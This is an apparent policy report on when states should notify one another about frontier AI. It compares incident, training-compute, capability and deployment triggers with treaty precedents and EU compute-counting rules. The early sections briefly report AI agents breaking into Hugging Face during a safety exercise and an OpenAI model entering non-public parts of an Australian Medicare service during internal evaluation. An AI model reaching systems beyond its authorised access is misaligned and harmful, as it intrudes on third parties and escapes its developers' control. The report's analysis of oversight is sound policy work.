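# When should a state notify others about frontier AI? Compute, capability and deployment triggers compared

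## What a notification trigger is, and what states have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel through which either government could alert the other to an incident involving artificial intelligence. This is the closest states have come so far to a duty to notify one another about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, most of which come from a handful of companies in those two countries. A notification here is a formal notice from one state to other states or to an international body, while a company's notice to its own government is a domestic report. Any duty to notify needs a trigger, the fact or event that makes the notice due. The US–China channel uses none of the three main candidates for frontier AI, which are the amount of computation used to train a model, the result of a test of what the model can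 do, and the decision to release it or put it to use.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

After talks in New York on 20 September with the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments published their versions of the outcome as the visit ended.

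In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. It said the next exchange would take place no later than November 2026 and that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's English text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". China's Commerce Ministry said He and Bessent would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

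The difference in vocabulary matters because a duty to notify has to cover a definite class of systems. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" when describing "the applicable emerging technologies", a phrase that Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. Beijing's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither government has published which technologies count as applicable.

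Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agenda did not list the work on testing, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later. The September proposal concerned incidents that could affect national security, the published texts just "incidents", and the November speech "serious" ones, all without a definition. EconoTimes found nothing in the public materials on what qualifies as reportable,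 who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report from late September, had already noted that neither the qualifying incidents nor a starting date had been specified.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not close the gap. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole. The readout does not mention the incident channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on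 "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so its report is weaker evidence than the readout.

Bessent also announced on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This rule governs use and does not require states to notify each other. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week, reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. As of late November 2026, no public text defines which incidents count. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

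Analysts have guessed at the missing definition. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious injury, property damage or financial loss. He gave the example of an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to stop work.

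The two suggestions give different answers for past incidents. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Triolo's wording would cover that incident, but Chan's arguably would not unless the losses turned out to be large. OpenAI has also disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, with no evidence that it reached individual patients' records. Australia would presumably have wanted to hear about this, but neither wording obviously covers it, since Australia is not one of the two countries and nobody has reported serious harm.

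### Notice after the event and notice before it

However the two governments define an incident, they would use a channel of this kind after something has gone wrong. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria for giving notice, one government could misread a technical accident as an attack. A prompt message could prevent that. An alert may also help the next victim if an agent is still spreading through networks. But an incident alert cannot warn other states about a dangerous model before it causes damage.

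The three triggers compared in the following sections are meant to give other states advance notice, while there is still time to repair vulnerable software, question the developer's government or prepare a response. No treaty obliges a state to notify others before one of its companies trains or releases an AI model, and no other international duty to do so appears to be in force. The September texts do not create one. Read strictly, they do not even require the two governments to report incidents, because the governments agreed to establish a channel but did not say when they must use it. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects is closer in subject, but sharing test methods is different from telling a rival that a particular model exists and has performed alarmingly well.

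Some companies do have to give prior notice. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a developer must notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a model reaches a set amount. Because this notice comes from a company, it is closer to a domestic report than to a notification between states.

It is uncertain how far states might go beyond notifying each other about incidents. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September result may already be close to the limit of what relations between Washington and Beijing allow. If McGuire is right, the choice of trigger matters politically as well as technically, because a rival state would find it easier to accept a trigger that reveals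 less about its companies' work.

### The four parts of a trigger

A workable notification trigger needs four parts: something to observe, a threshold, a deadline for giving notice, and a party able to confirm that the threshold has been crossed. The US–China channel so far has the first part and hints of the next two. It covers AI incidents, sets the threshold at "serious", and calls for notice "promptly" or something like it. The two governments have published nothing about confirmation.

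| Trigger | Thing observed | Line | Moment the notice falls due | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident (US–China channel) | Harm or intrusion involving a model | "Serious", without a definition | Soon after the event | Not stated |
| Training compute | Operations that go into training | A number of operations | At the plan, the start, the crossing or the end of training | The developer; perhaps whoever supplies the chips or the data centre |
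| Capability evaluation | Performance on tests | A stated level of dangerous ability | When the result is in | The developer, or an outside tester with access to the model |
| Release or deployment | A decision to put the model to use | Whatever counts as release or deployment | A fixed period before the act, or the act itself | Anyone, once a release is public; before that, mainly the developer |

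The parts can vary independently, and two duties that look alike on paper may differ considerably in practice. Suppose a training run proceeds at constant speed and ends at twice the amount of computation named in the rule. If notice is due when the run crosses that line, other states learn of the run halfway through. If notice is due when the developer commits to the plan, they learn of it before it begins, but they also receive some notices about runs that the developer later shrinks or cancels. The two versions differ only in when notice is due.

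Confirmation is the part most easily forgotten. Frontier models are mostly trained by companies, not governments, so states depend on those companies for the information they would pass on. Triolo argued that, for the incident channel, both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. Nearly every notification between states, including advance notice, depends on a domestic report, so states with weak domestic reporting rules will have little to pass on. Receiving states may also want a way to check that a state that has sent no notification has nothing to notify.

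### A model's life, from plan to update

Each trigger attaches to a different stretch of a model's life, so it helps to have the stages in order.

Before training a model, a developer decides on the model's size, the data and the number of chips. From these it can estimate the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that training will take. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. Multiplying speed by time gives the total, so a group of chips that sustains 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for five million seconds, about 58 days, performs 10²⁷ FLOP.

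Pre-training is the first large training run, in which the model learns from a vast, general body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes the model and extends its abilities by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. A figure for training compute can include or exclude post-training, and that choice can determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

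Developers test unfinished versions of a model, then run more tests once it is finished. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluations relevant to notification cover fields in which misuse or loss of control could cause mass harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply.

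Internal deployment means using the model inside the company that built it, for example to write software or help with research on the next model. It can start well before outsiders get access, and sometimes they never do. Release means giving outsiders access. The company may run the model as a service, which it can later restrict or withdraw. It may also publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which it cannot recall once others have copies.

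A model's capabilities can also change after release. The developer may give it further post-training, connect it to new tools, or get better results from the same weights by increasing inference compute, the operations used to run the trained model. A notice that was accurate when sent may therefore be out of date six months later.

These stages can overlap. OpenAI's model entered the Australian service during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise, so it was acting on the outside world before release. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the incident.

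### How to judge a trigger

This report uses five tests to compare triggers. One is measurability, which is whether two honest observers looking at the same model would agree that it has crossed the threshold. They could probably agree on a count of operations if they had the same records and counting rules, but it would be much harder for them to agree on whether an incident was "serious".

Resistance to avoidance is how well a trigger works when observers are dishonest or simply have a reason to avoid notification. A developer might keep a dangerous model without triggering a notification by dividing its training into pieces, testing it less thoroughly, or using it only in-house. Its government may have reasons to ignore this. Some ways of avoiding notification leave the developer with a weaker model or less revenue, and the size of that loss is a fair measure of how well a trigger resists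 avoidance.

A trigger should also remain useful as AI development changes. Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, which means that developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. A compute threshold that separated dangerous models from harmless ones when negotiators set it may no longer do so three years later. Triggers based on incidents hold up fairly well, because a hospital losing its computers is serious however the model responsible was developed.

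Lead time is the interval between a notice and the event other states would want warning of. An incident alert gives no lead time on the incident itself, because it is sent as the incident happens or afterwards. For the other triggers, lead time depends on which event is meant. A notice thirty days before release gives thirty days' warning of public access, but possibly none of internal deployment, which may have begun months earlier.

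The last test compares missed cases, in which a dangerous model triggers no notification, with needless notices, in which a harmless model triggers one. Suppose developers train forty large models in a year and four of them are dangerous. A low threshold might catch thirty models, including all four dangerous ones, and produce twenty-six needless notices. A high threshold that catches five models, three of them dangerous, produces only two needless notices but misses one dangerous model. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so to reduce both, negotiators would have to observe something that tracks danger more closely. How many needless notices they should accept to avoid one missed case depends on how much harm a notice does. A government that must tell a rival about its leading company's training run will consider that harm high, while a third country whose hospitals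 run on old software will consider it low.

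## How existing notification treaties define their triggers

Existing notification treaties use three kinds of trigger. Some set a numerical threshold, such as tonnes of a chemical or the number of soldiers on exercise. Others require notice when a state concludes that an activity on its territory may harm another country. A third group requires notice of a specific act, such as launching a missile. For frontier AI, the rough counterparts are training compute, the result of a capability evaluation, and release or deployment. The treaties have been in use long enough to show how each kind of trigger tends to fail.

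### Counting power stations, chemicals and troops

The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a state to notify its neighbours about planned projects that could damage their environment. Appendix I lists 22 kinds of activity (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, 2017). Some entries set a numerical minimum, such as 300 megawatts of heat output for a thermal power station, a 2,100-metre runway for an airport or 900 sows for a pig farm. Others indicate size only with an adjective, as in "Large dams and reservoirs".

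A listed project requires notice only if it is also "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact". UNECE's public leaflet *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention* presents listing and likely impact as two separate requirements. Officials therefore use the number to identify which projects to examine, and the state planning the project then judges the effect. Appendix III offers three criteria for unlisted activities (size, location and effects), but they bring a project under the treaty only if the states concerned agree. Without that agreement, a worried neighbour can demand only a discussion. When notice is due, the state must send it "as early as possible", and no later than it informs its own public.

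UNECE's 1992 *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* has the same two-part structure. It defines a "hazardous activity" as one where substances may be present at or above listed quantities and which is also "capable of causing transboundary effects". The listed quantity is 25 tonnes for chlorine but 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. Negotiators could set such different quantities because chemists know roughly how dangerous a tonne of each substance is.

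If each substance has its own threshold, a factory can hold several substances in amounts just below their limits. European Union law on industrial accidents addresses this by adding up the fraction of each limit that a site holds. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine (0.6 of the 25-tonne limit) and 0.45 tonnes of phosgene (0.6 of the 0.75-tonne limit) has a total of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, though neither substance exceeds its own limit. A compute rule could similarly add up training that a developer splits into several runs, provided someone can tell which runs belong together.

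Lists also need updating, which has been much faster under the accidents convention than under Espoo. The parties to the accidents convention revised its quantities in December 2014 to match a new UN system for classifying chemicals and to stay consistent with EU law. The change took effect for all of them on 19 December 2015, according to UNECE's *Amendments to Annex I of the Convention on the Transboundary Effects* (2014). Espoo's parties agreed a revised Appendix I in June 2004, but it came into force only in October 2017 because amendments need ratification by three quarters of the parties.

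The Vienna Document, a politically binding set of rules on military transparency among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), uses a purely numerical trigger that does not depend on intentions or likely harm. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state must notify the others of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. The version reproduced by CVCE (2005), a digital archive on European history, requires 42 days' notice. The document's forerunner, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, set the line at 25,000 troops and 21 days' notice, so states have tightened the rule over time.

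Larger exercises come with stricter requirements. The host must invite foreign observers if an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state may hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops only if it announced the exercise more than a year earlier. Other states can also send inspectors, but no state has to accept more than three inspections a year.

### Exercises just below the line

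Russia's large annual exercises have tested these numbers the most. NATO (2017) compared the troop totals that the Russian Defence Ministry announced each year with outside estimates. The table shows the years for which NATO gives both figures, and follows its account of which military districts the Vienna Document covers.

| Exercise | Announced troops | Estimated troops | Vienna Document applies |
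|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | 8,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| Zapad 2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 | Yes |
| Tsentr 2011 | 12,000 | 12,000 | No |
| Zapad 2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 | Yes |
| Vostok 2014 | 100,000 | 155,000 | No |
| Tsentr 2015 | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 | No |
| Kavkaz 2016 | 12,500 | 120,000 | Yes |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 | Yes |

All five troop figures announced in the covered districts are below 13,000, the level at which observers become compulsory. Russia twice announced about 100,000 troops where the rule did not apply.

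NATO is a party to this dispute, and estimates of troop numbers differ widely. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021* gives 100,000 troops for Zapad 2017, but Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) judged that the real number was almost certainly lower than Western reports had first suggested. Russian officials' own statements are better evidence. *Zapad-2017* (2017), from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Russia announced 12,500 troops for Kavkaz 2016 and afterwards declared a far higher total. The Estonian service quotes Russia's chief of the general staff as putting 20,000 troops at a single training ground during Zapad 2021. It seems well established that Russia under-reported its troop numbers, but the extent is unclear.

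Much of the dispute concerns which troops to count together. Under the Vienna Document, troops count towards the same exercise if it is "conducted under a single operational command". Russia said that Zapad 2017 involved 10,200 troops in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, and treated simultaneous manoeuvres elsewhere as separate events. NATO's spokesperson called them all "a single strategic exercise". Observers can count tanks in a satellite photograph, but they do not see the Russian orders that set out the chain of command. RFE/RL (2025) reported that three parallel exercises with Russia's allies could similarly mask the true size of Zapad 2025.

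Russia also had a lawful way around the deadline. If commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops, the state need only notify others when the exercise begins, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. Such "snap" exercises became routine after 2013. According to NATO, the Russian general staff counted 24 large ones by November 2017. The online journal War on the Rocks reports that one of them, in February 2014, involved 150,000 troops and served to hide the occupation of Crimea. The journal accepts that the Document permits snap exercises but argues that nobody meant states to use them routinely to avoid observation. The exception has a legitimate purpose, because armies need to test their readiness, but in this case it left Ukraine without the 42 days' notice it needed.

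The remedies have been weak. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution before the Assembly that called for lower thresholds, but governments only encouraged voluntary notice of exercises below the existing thresholds. They had also agreed to reissue the Document at least every five years, as the OSCE explained when it published the 2011 edition, but that edition was still current in 2023. The Arms Control Association attributes the deadlock to timing. Russia proposed changes before 2014, but the United States and its allies were not interested. When NATO members later wanted changes, Russia refused. States can also demand an explanation of a worrying military activity, even if nobody has notified it. Several tried this in April and December 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, but it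 did not prevent the invasion.

A state can volunteer notice of an activity that falls below the threshold. Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad-2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that Belarus cut its part of the Zapad 2025 exercise by almost half, to a likely 7,000 or 8,000 troops. That is below the threshold for notice, but Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* (2025) reports that Belarusian officials still planned to inform all states and invite observers. The threshold matters for states that do not want to reassure their neighbours and so would not volunteer notice.

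### When the notifying state judges the danger

A trigger based on likely harm avoids the problem of the exercise with 12,700 troops, because there is no numerical threshold to stay below. The general model is a set of articles on preventing transboundary harm that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 7, a state assesses a hazardous activity before authorising it. Under Article 8, if the assessment "indicates a risk of causing significant transboundary harm", the state must give "timely notification" to the state likely to be affected, pass on the technical information, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Risk here includes a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The articles are not a treaty, though international courts draw on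 the same principles.

When a duty to notify depends on a prior risk assessment, a state that does not assess the risk may never reach the point at which it must notify, and its failure to assess may be the only breach anyone can prove. Costa Rica built a road along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua, without properly assessing beforehand how the work might affect the river. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess, and so saw no need to decide whether it should also have notified Nicaragua. An AI developer that tests its model less thoroughly would put its government in a position similar to Costa Rica's.

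Espoo also offers a remedy when a state does check for cross-border harm but finds nothing worth reporting. A neighbour that has received no notice can ask for information and, if the two still disagree about whether significant harm is likely, refer the question to a commission of three experts. Each side appoints one, and those two choose the third. The commission has two months to give its opinion, or four if it needs them. Romania was the first to use the procedure, in 2004, over a shipping canal that Ukraine was dredging through the Danube delta. In July 2006 the experts found unanimously that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border, and in 2008 the parties to the convention declared Ukraine in breach. But the dredging had begun long before the experts gave their opinion, so the procedure did not give Romania the advance notice that the rule was meant to provide.

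States created the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident because the Soviet Union was late to warn others about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until two days later, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States had concluded the convention by September. It requires notice "forthwith" of an accident that has caused or may cause a release across borders which "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention doesn't define that significance by a level of radiation, so the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether the release meets the description.

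In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not found in nature. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that it came from any of its plants, and no state reported an accident. The levels measured in Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health, so even a government that knew of a leak could have argued that it had nothing to report. When the duty to notify depends on how serious an accident is, other states often cannot tell whether silence is a breach or a defensible judgement.

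The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give that judgement more structure than any of the other texts. Annex 2 puts four questions to health officials about an outbreak or similar event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

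A state that answers yes to two of the questions must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable, without going through the questions. The annex therefore combines a short list that leaves no room for argument with a general test for dangers not yet named.

The 24-hour limit runs from the assessment, not from the outbreak. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia, later identified as Covid-19. WHO asked the Chinese government about them the next day and received a reply on 3 January. Critics say China should have reported the cases sooner. It is difficult to prove that China broke the 24-hour rule, because outsiders would have to know when Chinese officials completed their assessment.

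Several governments tried to close this gap when states renegotiated the regulations. Russia and Malaysia proposed that states assess an event within 48 hours of their national contact point hearing of it, and India, the United States and New Zealand proposed much the same (WHO, 2023). States did not add this deadline to the duty to notify. Article 6 as amended in 2024, in the text reproduced by the Council of the EU, still requires notice "within 24 hours of assessment" and sets no time limit for the assessment. A separate annex does require countries to have the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but missing that target does not start the 24-hour notification period. The amendments were due to take effect for the last group of states on 19 September 2026 (WHO, 2024). States writing a notification rule for AI evaluations would also have to choose whether to count from the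 test result or from an earlier moment that the developer cannot postpone.

### Notice before a missile launch

Agreements on missile launches have the best record of the three kinds. Their trigger also once depended partly on judgement. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce launches that would go beyond their own territory "in the direction of the other Party". The 1988 agreement dropped the condition about direction and covers "any launch" of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each side must give the other the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours in advance. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay or a cancellation requires no second notice.

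Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption since the agreement came into force. It has outlasted most related arms control agreements. In 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia other data about its missiles, but a Russian deputy foreign minister said that launch notices would continue (China Daily, 2023). The commander of Russia's missile forces has since confirmed that both sides still send them, according to TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*. Russia also notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. Most of this evidence comes from the two governments, but each has satellites that detect launches and would have reason to complain if the other failed to give notice.

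More ambitious agreements did worse. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to report shorter-range missiles and space launches as well, before and after the event, and to share warning data in a joint centre in Moscow. The plan failed over funding, liability, taxes and a dispute about missile defence. The Hague Code of Conduct, which a much larger group of states adopted in 2002, calls for them to "exchange pre-launch notifications" for ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the type, launch area, time window and planned direction, but sets no minimum notice period. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States sent none. In 2010 the United States agreed to announce most of its launches, partly to bring Russia back, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Members keep the notices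 confidential, so Alberque and colleagues could not establish how well either country complies today. China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined, though China did tell the United States and some other countries before it tested a missile over the Pacific in 2024.

An event trigger covers only the events named in the agreement. In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other at least 72 hours before the start of a five-day window for testing ballistic missiles, but they left out cruise missiles. The agreement therefore did not apply in March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. India did not use its hotlines and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. Including cruise missiles would not have produced a warning, because nobody can announce an accident in advance. Unplanned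 events need a second trigger, like the one the US–China channel for AI incidents is supposed to supply.

### Where the comparison with software fails

These precedents apply only partly to frontier AI. A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1992, so the parties to the accidents convention could leave its threshold quantities unchanged for two decades and then revise them mainly to fit a new classification. A compute threshold would need frequent revision because it loses accuracy as algorithmic efficiency improves. Espoo and the Vienna Document suggest that states may take more than a decade to agree on a single revision.

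Outsiders also had independent ways to notice when something was wrong. Swedish instruments picked up the fallout from Chernobyl, satellites can detect missile launches, and patients carry diseases into other countries, where doctors can identify them. A dangerous model used only inside a company may leave no such trace. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Everyone can see a public release, but by then advance notice has lost most of its value.

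The environmental rules also depend on identifying which states an activity may harm. Espoo requires a state to notify the neighbours it thinks a planned project may affect, and its definition of transboundary impact excludes effects "exclusively of a global nature". The International Law Commission's articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A model whose weights are public can be used against a hospital on any continent, so limiting notification to the states likely to be affected would exclude few states.

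Espoo also relies on domestic permitting. It applies to projects that need a decision from a public authority, so a government learns of a planned power station when the builder asks for permission. Most countries don't require a permit to train an AI model, so their governments have to rely on a separate domestic report.

States also have less reason to give notice about AI than about missile tests. Announcing a missile test protects the state conducting it, because the other side might otherwise mistake the launch for an attack, and reveals little that satellites would not show a day later. Notice of a training run or an alarming test result could reveal to a rival how far ahead a company is, and the state giving notice gets much less in return. The success of the 1988 agreement is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a similar rule for AI, even one with an equally clear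 trigger.

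## Counting training compute and setting the threshold

A limit on training compute, like a limit on chlorine or troops, works only if everyone counts the same things. Developers can estimate the total with a one-line calculation, based on either the model's design or the machines that train it. It is harder to agree on which operations to count, where to set the threshold, and how another state could check a figure that ultimately comes from a company.

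### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and from its training data, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

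training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly that of NVIDIA's H100, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 40% utilisation and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. The same run would take 58 days at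 20% and 19 days at 60%.

Misunderstanding one input can make either method's estimate badly wrong. "Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion at a time, putting the full trillion into the formula gives ten times the true compute. The hardware method relies on a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations per second, so an inspector who assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit would miss half the operations.

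With good information, the two methods agree fairly well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough to apply both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They note that this is small compared with the tenfold steps between thresholds, but it matters for a model close to a threshold. Suppose the design method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10²⁵, so that only the second estimate exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵. They propose requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here that is about 9.5 × 10²⁴, so the model would stay below the threshold.

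The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are looser, letting developers choose either method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.17 × 10²⁵. Russia held a string of exercises with just under 13,000 announced troops, so negotiators should expect some governments to use whatever margin the rules allow.

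For notices between states, the hardware method has the advantage that a count of chips and days reveals little about how a company builds its models, whereas parameter and token counts are close to trade secrets. But the method can't separate different kinds of work on the same chips, so it suits a rule that counts all compute better than one that exempts some kinds of work.

### What belongs in the total

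A recital of the EU AI Act defines cumulative training compute as covering whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including fine-tuning, pre-training and the production of synthetic data. The European Commission reads this as a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but lists exceptions.

Post-training is the biggest point of disagreement. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, because the known statistical link between compute and performance is for pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep measuring. The second reason is weaker now. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, and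 Erben and colleagues admit they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

Reinforcement learning can shift the balance much further, because a model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to produce each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games were valuable mainly to the version of the program that played them.

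Even if a threshold counts post-training compute, it can miss large gains in capability made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. If the improvement took few operations, the model would remain below 10²⁵ FLOP under any method of counting.

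The experts and the Commission disagree about when to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when other developers could reuse the data, treating it like any other dataset. The Commission's guidelines include it unless the data is publicly accessible. They also count discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

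Unlike rejected samples, exploratory research and discarded experiments don't have to be counted, even though they can use a great deal of compute and teach the company how to do the successful run. Developers also need not count tests of the finished model or the compute used to train a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, a technique called distillation. The distillation exception gives developers one way to stay under a threshold, which the next section discusses.

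Different rules for counting the training compute of combined models can give totals that differ tenfold. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and merges them into one mixture of experts, the Commission's guidelines add up the training compute behind all the weights, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would provisionally count only the largest of the ten, or 10²⁵ FLOP, reasoning that combining models doesn't add up their abilities. They accept that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

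When a company continues to train its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the extra compute to the total. When a different company modifies the model, it normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure and the model counts as posing systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

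A treaty would need its own version of all these rules. If it contained only the number 10²⁵ and left the counting to national law, two governments could count the training compute of the same merged model in good faith and still disagree about whether a notice was due.

### Where laws and treaty drafts draw the line

Every compute threshold now in law triggers a domestic report or a publication, not a notification between states. Draft international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware internationally and finds numerical thresholds in four (Scher et al., 2025; Miotti et al., 2025; Aguirre, 2025; Al Ramiah et al., 2025). None of the four has legal force.

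| Rule or draft | Threshold | Legal status | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Non-binding interpretation of the Act | Indication that a model is "general-purpose", which brings documentation and copyright duties |
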